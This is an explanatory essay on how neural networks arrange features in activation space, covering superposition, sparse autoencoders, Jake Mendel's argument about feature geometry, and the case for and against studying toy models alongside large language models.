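# Toy models and frontier models in the study of how neural networks arrange their features

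## What are features, toy models and frontier models?

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms the list it receives. Nobody decides in advance what the intermediate numbers should mean. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out their meaning after training, and much of it now involves geometry. Concepts seem to correspond, at least roughly, to directions and curves in a high-dimensional space. Their arrangement relative to one another is called the feature geometry, and it follows patterns that current theory explains only in part. Researchers study these patterns in tiny networks built for this purpose and in large language models, the systems behind products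 such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Activations, directions and features

A layer's activations are the numbers it holds while the network processes one input. They form a vector, which is a point in the layer's activation space, where each number has its own axis. In a language model, this space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Most intuitions from two dimensions carry over. The one important exception is that a high-dimensional space has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

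Researchers make most of these measurements with the dot product and cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so (3, 4) and (2, 1) give 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. If one vector has length 1, the dot product gives how far the other extends along it, so researchers use it to measure how far an activation extends in a given direction. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, so it doesn't depend on their size. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (2, 1), it is about 0.89.

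A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing to any. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts as a feature any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a network's internal state or change by editing that state.

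Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The idea became popular in 2013 with word embeddings, which are vectors that a model learns for individual words. Researchers noticed that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen", which suggested that the same direction leads from male to female across different words. How well such arithmetic works depends on the test. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, scored 75% on one kind of analogy question and below 30% on a larger benchmark.

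The linear representation hypothesis extends the idea from words to whole activations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write it as a sum:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x)·w₁ + f₂(x)·w₂ + … + f_d(x)·w_d

Here x is the input, h(x) is the activation vector, f₁(x) is the value of the first feature on that input, w₁ is that feature's direction, and so on for all d features. For a French sentence about a dog, the activation is roughly the "French" direction plus the "dog" direction, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Computing whether a text is in French may be complicated, but the hypothesis concerns only the last step, from feature values to activations.

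The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is that all features are directions, and it has known counterexamples. The weak version is that some features are directions, which is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. It can also be unclear which direction belongs to a feature, since a network may write the feature along one direction and read it along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these two directions can be almost orthogonal, though they must nearly coincide if both vectors have lengths close to 1.

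### Superposition and interference

A space with m dimensions holds at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than m features in that space, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also includes part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

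*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three features, A, B and C, in two dimensions. Their directions are arrows of length 1 at 120° to one another, like the spokes of the Mercedes badge, so any two have a dot product of −½. If only A is present, at strength 1, the reading along A is 1 and the readings along B and C are −½ each, which is interference. A ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes both false readings and leaves all three values exactly right. When features occur together, however, interference can still distort the readings after the ReLU.

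| Features present | Readings of A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two of the three features are present, the reading for each is half its true strength. When all three are present, their arrows cancel and the activation is the same as for an input that contains none of them, so no method of reading the activation could tell those two inputs apart.

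The arrangement therefore relies on features seldom coinciding, and sparsity makes that likely. If each of the three features is present on one input in 100, independently of the others, two or more coincide on roughly one input in 3,400. That much error is worth accepting to fit a third feature into a space with room for two. If each were present half the time, half of all inputs would produce errors. Shi and colleagues calculate the error in an even smaller case, two features that point opposite ways along a single line. Let p be the probability that each is present. Keeping one feature and dropping the other gives an expected squared error of p, while keeping both gives 2p², which is less whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01 the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002.

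Language seems to be sparse enough. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people of modest fame, including some of the paper's own authors, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The calculations above also assume that features occur independently, which is false of words like "December" and "Christmas", and much of the debate over toy models concerns that assumption.

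Features can overlap without being stored usefully, so Prieto and colleagues add a second condition to their definition of superposition, which is that some decoder (a procedure for reading the activations) must recover the value of every feature in the set to within a fixed tolerance. Superposition also depends on the angles between features, so a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs does not prove it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain this neuron, but as Shi and colleagues point out, so would a set of orthogonal feature directions that lie at an angle to the neurons' axes.

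### When a feature is a curve

A single direction represents some quantities poorly. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text to predict where the line will break. The model represents counts from 1 to 150 along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional part of its activation space. A single direction would not keep neighbouring counts distinct enough, and 150 orthogonal directions would be wasteful. A curve or surface along which a represented quantity varies is called a feature manifold. Days of the week, which lie around a circle, are the standard example.

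Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, adapt the formula so that each term may be a point on a curved surface instead of a multiple of one fixed direction. The activation is still a sum with few active terms. The linear representation hypothesis is then the special case in which every surface is a straight ray. They admit that the word "manifold", which has a strict meaning in mathematics, is "partly hope". The phrase "weak linear representation hypothesis" also has more than one meaning. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) uses it for this sum of manifolds, while Lee and colleagues use it to mean that some features are directions.

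### The measuring techniques

Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model. The main instrument for estimating one is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. That stock is its dictionary. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained, an encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a strength for every dictionary entry, using a ReLU so that no strength is negative. A decoder then rebuilds the vector:

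x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

where d₁, d₂ and the rest are the dictionary directions and b is a constant offset. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty drives most strengths to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, with eight billion activation vectors as training data and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries. To interpret an entry, researchers look at the texts on which it is strongest and at what changes when they alter it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a similar procedure.

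The method assumes that the linear representation hypothesis is true, because its formula applies the hypothesis in reverse. When the network represents something along a curve, the dictionary splits the curve into several entries. Gurnee and colleagues found ten entries that divide up the character-count curve, including one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Each entry looks like a separate feature unless all ten are plotted together.

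Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most. Keeping only the first few gives a simpler picture of the cloud. Gurnee and colleagues used PCA to find their six dimensions, which hold 95% of the variance among the average activations for the 150 counts. UMAP draws high-dimensional points on a flat map, keeping near neighbours together where possible. Clusters on the map are informative, but the distances between far-apart clusters are much less so.

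A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, fitted to predict a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. A probe's accuracy can mislead whether it is high or low. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a probe that predicted the character count almost perfectly (an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect), although the counts lie on a curve, not a line. In the example of two features on a single line, no linear probe can explain more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are, but a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly once they are rare enough.

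A probe may also fail because researchers chose the wrong features to probe for. Researchers trained a network on the moves of Othello games and then probed it for black and white pieces, but the accuracy was only 62–75%. That looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah, one of Elhage's co-authors, argued that the network might be using other features, and when Neel Nanda probed for "my piece" and "your piece", the accuracy rose to 99%. The hypothesis had passed a real test, but the episode also shows how easily its defenders could explain away a failure, since they can nearly always propose a different set of features.

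Steering goes further than probing because the researcher adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, then observes how the output changes. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote more about the bridge. Steering is less reliable than this example suggests. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists some of the reasons: directions can change between layers or languages, and they are rarely exactly orthogonal, so changing one feature affects others.

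### Toy models, large models and full analysis

A toy model is a small network, simple enough to analyse completely, which researchers usually train on data they have constructed themselves. A large model is a language model with billions of parameters (its weights and other learned numbers), trained on a vast body of ordinary text. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given date. The distinction matters for reading the evidence because few of the large models in this literature are frontier models. Nearly all the language models in Lee and colleagues' table of evidence have openly available weights, such as GPT-2 and versions of Llama with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The exception is Claude 3 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. Word embedding models and small language models, such as the one-layer network of Bricken and colleagues, fall between toy and large models because they learn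 from real text but are still small enough to analyse in detail.

To analyze a network completely, a researcher must know the data and the features, and must have an account of the weights that predicts what the network does. An experimenter who constructs the data knows both the data and the features. The features are then ground truth, meaning they are known to be correct, because the experimenter put them there. Elhage and colleagues say this is why they could study superposition in their toy models, since the features of real networks are unknown.

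The third requirement is much harder to meet than the size of the networks would suggest. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, as a challenge. Explaining a network here means estimating its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running it on examples. One family of networks is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. Its output is made up of linear pieces, so ARC could check them one at a time, and found that the boundary between the network's two answers is very slightly off. From the size of that offset, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

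ARC also has a stricter test, which measures in bits how much remains surprising after the explanation, including any coincidences the explanation relies on. A network is fully understood if the remaining surprise is no greater than the amount of optimisation that went into choosing its weights. The 10-parameter network plausibly passes, with about 40 bits. ARC "more-or-less" understands another network with 32 parameters. In a network with 432 parameters, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons compute, but most of the others have dense connections, and the researchers could not adequately estimate the network's accuracy.

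By that standard, many networks that people call toy models are not fully understood, even where their features and geometry are known. But methods of analysis are improving. For wide networks with random weights, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports that calculating the expected output from the weights is more efficient than trying random inputs. AI models have also become good at reading small networks. In an experiment in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), a model had to state, from the weights, a network's action after each of fifteen histories of an opponent's play, and 34 of its 36 replies were exact. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks on small networks, and there the AI model Astra passed 1,218 cases,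 570 of them without running the network. These results are limited, because a random network has learned nothing that needs explaining, and predicting fifteen actions is much easier than being accurate on every possible input. Still, "small enough to analyse" will probably include larger networks in a few years.

Most detailed analyses of mechanisms concern small models, narrow tasks or synthetic benchmarks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), and there is a large gap between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in a frontier system, the kind people most want to understand. ARC argues that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with what it spends on partly understanding incredibly complex ones. But researchers can probe, steer and map many of the large models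 directly, so studying small ones needs a justification if the aim is to understand how features are arranged in the largest.

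## Why does superposition not explain where features lie?

One justification for small models starts from a gap in the theory. Superposition explains why features overlap, but not why one particular feature lies next to another. In June 2024 Jake Mendel argued that this gap is a large one, in Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. (Apollo Research is an AI safety organisation, where Mendel worked at the time.)

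### Mendel's argument

The argument begins with a test of whether someone understands an activation space. They should be able to describe it in concepts they understand, and a listener who has only that description should be able to build a functionally equivalent space. The copy can differ from the original as long as it preserves everything that matters.

Mendel then writes out the best description that superposition allows. It lists perhaps 100 million features, each with a short explanation in words. The activation on any input is the sum of the directions of the features present, and those directions can have any nearly orthogonal arrangement. This last claim comes from the basic theory, which Elhage and colleagues state in terms of almost-orthogonal directions. The number of such directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so there are a huge number of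 possible arrangements, and the simple version of the theory gives no reason to expect one over another.

The next premise is that the real arrangement carries information. A listener who put all the right features in the wrong places would have a space that a model could use less well, so the description fails the test. Mendel assumes that the description is otherwise adequate, with sparse autoencoders that reconstruct activations perfectly and features that have precise verbal definitions. Real dictionaries meet neither condition, but the argument doesn't depend on their faults.

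Mendel seems right that handing over the autoencoder's decoder matrix would not repair the explanation. This table of numbers gives the direction of every dictionary entry, so the listener could put each feature in its place, but nobody understands the matrix. If a huge table of numbers counted as an explanation, the network's own weights would count too, and there would have been nothing to interpret in the first place.

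The test doesn't specify whether the listener may also adjust the later layers of the network. If those layers stay fixed, placement matters trivially, because even rotating the whole space would break the network. If they can adapt, they could still read off each feature fairly well from a random arrangement, but they would lose the relations between features. For example, when the days of the week lie in order around a circle, a single rotation takes any day to the day three days later, whereas with seven unrelated directions, a layer has to learn separately where each day goes. Mendel's premise is interesting only if networks use such relations.

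### Circles, clusters and splitting

Researchers have found the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order around circles in language models. Mendel stresses the order, which is more surprising than if the weekdays were merely close together. Under random placement in a high-dimensional space, every day would be about equally far from every other. Even if something forced the seven days onto a circle, they could go round it in 360 orders (counting rotations and mirror images as the same), and only one of these is the calendar's. For the months, the chance of getting the right order at random is about 1 in 20 million.

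Clusters are a more general problem for random placement. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, whatever the features mean, so a UMAP plot of such directions should be a shapeless cloud. Bricken and colleagues instead found tight clusters for Arabic script, base64 (a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits) and many other contexts. The angles between similar entries are also small in the full space, so the clusters aren't just a product of flattening it into a map. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the entries for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the Golden Gate Bridge entry, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries are further still.

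Features also form structures at larger scales. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) reports that mathematics and code features together occupy a "lobe" of the space, and that the cloud of all features stretches much further in some directions than in others. It also reports parallelograms like the one formed by man, woman, king and queen, which may appear only after researchers remove irrelevant directions such as word length. The paper doesn't explain why these structures form.

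Mendel's other evidence is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one entry into several nearby ones. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 entry in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more in one of 16,384. The three entries make real distinctions, as one responds more to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. Even the digits entry helps predict the next token. The tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that the next token is not a digit. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" entry became two and then eleven as the dictionary grew from 1 million entries to 4 million and 34 million.

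Feature splitting conflicts with random placement because one dictionary entry can represent several features only if they are already close together. If eleven features have directions of length 1, all at right angles to each other, the best single direction captures only 9% of each one's squared length. If every pair instead has a cosine similarity of 0.8, it captures 82%. A small dictionary gets a sensible "San Francisco" entry because the features that entry covers are close together.

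These results led Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 toy models, to conclude that their earlier picture was missing something crucial. In that picture, which they call "isotropic superposition", features repel one another and spread out roughly evenly. Related features might cluster because they tend to be present together, but Bricken and colleagues thought a more central reason was that related features have similar effects on the output. The base64 entries for letters and for digits predict nearly the same next tokens, so it makes sense for their directions to be similar.

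Splitting is the weakest of the three pieces of evidence because part of it may be an artefact of the autoencoder. The training penalty favours using few entries, so a dictionary may create a dedicated entry for a common combination of features that the network keeps separate. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give another reason for caution in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume a sparse form of the linear representation hypothesis and call its feature directions atoms. They then prove that larger dictionaries, with suitable sparsity, should recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. They tested this on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Some broad entries disappeared as the dictionary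 grew and then came back in the largest ones, so splitting can be a temporary effect that occurs at intermediate dictionary sizes.

This makes an endless hierarchy of ever finer features less likely, but it doesn't show that features are placed at random. The theorems require the atoms' directions to be distinct enough to tell apart, which random directions usually are, but they don't predict which atoms will be neighbours.

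### An attempt to build the copy

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) comes close to carrying out Mendel's thought experiment. The researchers took real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 Small and noted which dictionary entries were active and how strongly. They then replaced each entry with another that is active about equally often, keeping the strengths the same. The resulting features have realistic frequencies but are chosen without regard to how they relate. For a better copy, the researchers also chose substitutes whose cosine similarities to the strongest entry matched those in the original.

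To compare the copies, they moved a real activation towards each kind of target in 100 small steps and recorded the step at which the network's final layer changed fastest.

| Target | Average step of fastest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 41.1 |
| Copy with matched similarities | 43.5 |
| Bag of features | 49.6 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 52.5 |

The bag behaved more like a random point than like a real activation, and matching the similarities removed most of the difference from real activations. That supports Mendel, though less strongly than the table suggests. The bags lay further from the starting points than the better copies did, and the difference in behaviour between the two shrank when Giglemiani and colleagues adjusted for distance. Real activations also sit on plateaus, where a small disturbance hardly affects the final layer, and the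 better copies' plateaus were less pronounced. The experiment shows that a list of features with their frequencies isn't enough to build a realistic activation. It doesn't show that another arrangement of the same features would work worse, because it recombined GPT-2's own feature directions without moving them.

### Would a table of correlations be enough?

The strongest objection to Mendel's essay concerns a concession it makes. Mendel allows that a more sophisticated account of superposition might include the correlations between features and treat only the remaining details as random. A later reviewer who mostly agreed with the essay complained that this is "giving the entire game away", because a full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the arrangement of the features.

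Whether the table determines the arrangement of features depends on what it contains. If it lists the cosine similarity between every pair of feature directions, it determines the whole arrangement, apart from rotations and reflections of the space. But such a table is the decoder matrix in another form, so it restates the geometry without explaining it. A table of how often features occur together would be much more interesting, because those frequencies are facts about text. If they determined the geometry, the explanation would come from outside the network.

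Co-occurrence explains some of Mendel's examples. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia, and it produced both clusters of related words and a circle of months, since January appears more often with February and December than with August. Correlations also affected placement in the 2022 toy models of Elhage and colleagues, where features that occur together took orthogonal directions when there was room and lay side by side when there wasn't. Mendel attacks the simplest version of superposition, in which "any arrangement will do", and the order of the months is weaker evidence against a version that includes correlations.

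Still, co-occurrence alone doesn't determine how features are arranged. Prieto and colleagues gave a network twelve features whose correlations form a ring and varied the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions the features formed a circle, with six to ten they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve they were all orthogonal. The correlations were the same throughout, so predicting the arrangement also requires knowing how many dimensions the network has.

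Some geometry appears even when inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to say in which direction one American city lies from another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, yet the network arranged the cities as a map. When the researchers kept only the two map coordinates in the network's representation of each city, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only those coordinates, it fell to 22%, roughly what guessing among four answers would give. The network formed the map because the task required it. The experiment is also the clearest support for Mendel's premise that networks use the relations between features.

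Mendel is undecided on whether such a table would count as understanding. For 100 million features, the table would have about 5,000 trillion entries. That is thousands of times more than the one trillion in a decoder matrix for a layer of 10,000 dimensions, which Mendel has already refused to accept. A short rule that generates the table could count as understanding. The months have such a rule, since months close together in the year tend to appear together in text. Whether most features have a similar rule is an open question, and the correlation reply succeeds only to the extent that they do.

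### Are the circles exceptional?

Mendel suspects that researchers found circles because of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. A circle fits in two dimensions, so it shows up on an ordinary plot. Researchers had also already seen one in a small network analyzed by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which used a circle to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Mendel concludes that important structure is probably everywhere, and that "superposition plus an occasional circle" is an unnatural belief.

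The streetlight effect is a reason to distrust the count of known shapes, but it isn't evidence that there are many more. The team that found the weekday circles had searched fairly widely. They grouped dictionary entries by the similarity of their directions and plotted 500 groups from GPT-2 Small. About a dozen looked as if they might have interesting structure, including years and sums of money. Of roughly 2,000 groups from the larger model Mistral 7B, only the weekdays and the months clearly stood out. But flat plots would miss anything complicated. The character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs six dimensions, and researchers found it because they were studying a particular behaviour. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, now describes curved geometry as "abundant" and compares dictionary entries to the blind men in the proverb who each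 touch one part of an elephant.

Clusters of related features are common, and they are enough to rule out random placement, even if circles are not found everywhere. It is much less certain how much of the space has a more exact shape.

### Three kinds of theory

Mendel sees three ways the gap might close. The most pessimistic is that no general theory exists and each circle, tetrahedron or cluster needs its own explanation. He finds this plausible but thinks it is too early to conclude it. It would become more likely if researchers kept finding new shapes and if a rule that worked for one group of features kept failing on the next. The evidence so far is somewhat more encouraging, since co-occurrence and the needs of a task together account for circles, clusters and maps.

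Another possibility is to keep superposition and add a general theory of where features lie. The nearest existing idea is a tree in which broad features branch into narrower ones, as they do when dictionary entries split. Mendel doubts that a tree could explain a circle, and Bricken and colleagues found that entries merge as well as split from one dictionary size to the next, which a tree doesn't allow. The best evidence for any such theory would be a stable list of features and a rule that predicts where they lie in a model nobody has examined yet. The persistent entries that Peng and colleagues found are a start on the list, although they come from embedding models and nearly a third of the entries didn't persist.

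Mendel gives "quite substantial probability" to the third outcome, in which a new theory replaces superposition. He imagines a space where the distance between any two sentences equals their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near those about boats and near those about blue things, so the space would be full of clusters. A sparse autoencoder might find these clusters well, even though they would only be a consequence of how the space is arranged. The success of autoencoders is therefore weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also points out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without superposition.

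A replacement theory would gain support if lists of features kept changing no matter how good the dictionaries became, or if features didn't combine as a sum of parts should. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives some evidence of the latter. Adding an adjective to a noun, as in "blue boat", can switch off many of the dictionary entries that were active for the noun alone, even though the phrase still refers to a boat. This could reflect a flaw in the autoencoder or the way the network itself represents phrases. As Mendel acknowledges, better reconstruction would count against a replacement, because fewer rival theories could explain it.

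The theory of superposition currently seems somewhat more likely to be extended than replaced, mainly because how features co-occur already predicts some of their geometry and many dictionary entries are stable. But in a language model nobody can check a dictionary against the true features, so it is hard to tell whether the theory is wrong or the method for finding features is poor. That is a large part of why Mendel wants researchers to study toy models as well as large ones.

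## What are the arguments for and against studying small models?

Mendel's essay for Apollo Research ends with four ways to look for a better theory of where features lie. The most popular is to train more sparse autoencoders on large language models and study the results. These results are certainly relevant if the aim is to understand autoencoders on large models, and enough odd observations might make the theory behind them obvious. For example, Mendel found it easier to explain what was wrong with superposition after researchers discovered that language models represent the days of the week in a circle.

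Researchers can also look directly for structure in a language model's activations and make a careful case that part of the space is, for example, a polyhedron or a curved surface. They could then train an autoencoder on that part and see which dictionary entries it produces. With enough examples, they might learn to recognise the signs of a shape in a dictionary before finding the shape in the activations.

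Theory is another way to study how networks arrange their features. The idea of superposition came from sparse coding and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. Mendel is least confident that anyone should work on theory alone, because ideas may come more easily to people who also run experiments.

In a toy model, the researcher knows the right answer and can work out in detail how the network reaches it. Mendel thinks toy models have huge advantages that the field underrates. The main downside, which he calls obvious and substantial, is that nobody can be sure the lessons apply to language models. There are several arguments for studying toy models, and each has its own weakness.

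### Known answers

Even large disagreements are hard to settle by studying language models. Some people think feature geometry doesn't matter, and others think it shows that autoencoders have achieved nearly nothing. Mendel thinks neither view is insane. A network whose workings are known could help decide between them. His favorite project is to train a network to imitate a Boolean circuit (a fixed arrangement of operations such as AND, OR and NOT), work out by hand which circuit it has learned, and check whether an autoencoder would have led to the same answer.

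One argument against studying small models is that whoever builds one also decides much of what it will show. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, a network compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover the list. It uses the same weights for both steps, with no ReLU between them. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a blog post about the design, explains that this is convenient because there are half as many weights to learn and a single grid of numbers shows all the interference. According to the post, the designers could only hope that superposition would appear in the same way without these simplifications.

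Each feature enters a toy model as one number in a list, so the features are already separate before training starts. A language model's input doesn't list the properties of a text separately, so a toy model that gives each feature a direction is weak evidence that language models do the same.

A toy model whose features are known in advance can show whether an autoencoder finds features that really are directions. It can't show that a language model's features are directions, which is the question people argue about. The test is still useful, especially when the autoencoder fails, because a method that fails on a case designed to suit it is unlikely to do better on a language model.

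### Changing one thing at a time

In a toy model, a researcher can set the frequency of a feature directly. With a large language model, a researcher could make the word "December" rarer by editing the training text and training the model again, but the edit would change thousands of other statistics, and training such a model twice is very expensive.

One argument against studying small models is that a variable's effect in a large model may depend on other variables. In the ring of twelve features that Prieto and colleagues studied, the shape depended on the number of dimensions as well as the correlations. Someone who varied only the correlations in a five-dimensional network might have wrongly concluded that ring-shaped correlations always produce circles.

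Varying several things together would catch this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten variables with three settings each would require 59,049 experiments. Large models also differ from toy models in ways nobody has listed, and a grid of experiments covers only the variables the researcher thought of.

### Complete analysis

Researchers who fully understand a network can test their understanding by building a better one. ARC did this with small networks that find the second-largest number in a list. The trained 32-parameter network is right 98.5% of the time, while a version whose weights the researchers chose by hand, using what they had learned, is right 99.99% of the time. The handmade version of the 10-parameter network makes no errors.

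But a complete analysis of a small model teaches little if the model doesn't resemble the ones we want to understand, and ARC's work gives this objection some support. The researchers checked every linear piece of the smallest network's output, which would be infeasible for a deep network because the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth.

The 432-parameter network shows a different risk, which is that researchers can understand a good way to do a task without understanding how the trained network does it. Some of its neurons track the largest number so far with one position left out, and the researchers used this idea to build by hand a network that scores 99%, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But the handmade network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, and the researchers couldn't match up most of the neurons.

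ARC argues for continuing this work because large language models can easily perform these tasks, so anyone who wants to understand a language model fully will first have to understand networks like these. That seems right, but it only makes understanding small networks a prerequisite. Failure to understand a network with 432 parameters makes a full understanding of large models less likely, while success would make it only slightly more likely, since the hardest part of a large model may be something that no small one contains.

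Studying feature geometry is less demanding than ARC's research, because a researcher can explain where a toy model's features lie without being able to calculate the model's error rate.

### Speed and cost

A toy model that represents 20 features in 10 dimensions has 220 parameters and trains in moments on a laptop. Mendel counts quick iteration as an advantage. It also lets more people do the research, since a student who can't train a large model can still train a thousand toy models.

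A less discussed drawback of small models is that they train quickly enough for a researcher to keep changing the data, the size and the training penalties until the months form the circle the researcher wants. The more models the researcher tries, the weaker the evidence from a match with a frontier model, and a reader who sees only the successful model can't account for the others.

### Mendel's two safeguards

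Mendel thinks researchers can reduce the risk of irrelevance by basing each toy model on a specific hypothesis from thinking about larger models, and by studying a broad range of toy models without relying too heavily on any of them.

Researchers who start from a hypothesis have less freedom to try toy models until one resembles a large model. But this isn't enough, because a toy model designed to reproduce the circular arrangement of months seen in large models will probably reproduce it. A better test is whether the toy model also predicts something about large models that nobody has looked for yet.

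The advice to study many toy models has a long history in biology. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended treating the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models all lead to the same result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. Levins called such a result a robust theorem.

His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to tolerate a broader range of conditions. He derived it from a geometric model with two habitats, a calculation with a continuous range of environments, and a model of one gene with two variants. The gene model mattered because the other two ignored genetics.

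Levins also described a result that fails when the assumptions change. One can derive from the standard equation for population growth that species which multiply faster have smaller populations on average. This happens because a high growth rate in the equation also makes the population fall faster when there are too many animals, an effect nobody intended when they defined the rate. Adding predators can reverse the result. Suppose the environment can hold 1,000 animals and predators take 10% of the population a year. A species that can grow by 20% a year then settles at 500 animals, and one that can grow by 50% settles at 800. A toy model of features could easily contain an assumption that matters as much as leaving out predators does here.

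In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) were sceptical of robustness, the agreement of different models on a result. Models may agree because they share an assumption, and if all of them are false, it isn't clear why their agreement should be evidence about the world. *Strategies of model building in population genetics* defends Levins on this point and argues that robustness is close enough to confirmation to be useful.

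The criticism is fairly strong against toy models of superposition, because many of them give the network a list of separate features and train it to reproduce the list. Ten models that share this setup provide little more evidence than one, since they could all be misleading in the same way. A range of toy models is broad only if it varies the assumptions that critics doubt. Prieto and colleagues did better in this respect, since their networks for word lists and for directions between cities produced orderly geometry for different reasons.

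### Is the trade-off forced?

Most of these objections are about a trade-off between control and realism. Levins argued that biologists face a similar trade-off, because a manageable model can't maximize generality, realism and precision at once. Fishery biologists gave up generality to make precise predictions about one species over a short period. Physicists who moved into biology often gave up realism and wrote general equations that left out complications, much as a physics problem might assume a frictionless surface. Levins himself preferred to give up precision and predict only which of two quantities would be larger.

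Research on feature geometry also involves trade-offs between realism, precision and generality. The study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters is realistic and precise, but it concerns one behaviour of one model. A toy model of superposition gives exact and general results, but about a network with no practical use. The claim that related features tend to lie close together is general and fairly realistic, but it doesn't predict any particular angle between them.

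The reasons behind the trade-off apply less well to neural networks. Levins imagined a complete model of an ecosystem, with perhaps 100 linked equations, and thought it would fail because there would be too much to measure, the equations would be too hard to solve, and the solution would mean nothing to us. Anyone with access to a neural network can read every weight exactly and run the whole network as often as their budget allows. Only the last problem remains, since the network is a perfect model of itself but is incomprehensible to us.

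Philosophers have disagreed about whether Levins's trade-off between generality, realism and precision is necessary. Orzack and Sober argued that the three can't always vary independently, which would undermine the idea that improving one always means sacrificing another. Jay Odenbaugh replied in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (2003) that Levins was describing a practical problem, which arises because biological systems are complex and scientists' abilities are limited. *Forty years of 'the strategy'* also reads Levins's 1966 paper as a justification for using several idealised models. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* (Rice, 2025) examines a trade-off close to the one between control and realism. Rice concludes from three case studies that the best balance depends heavily on context and that there is no strict theoretical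 limit.

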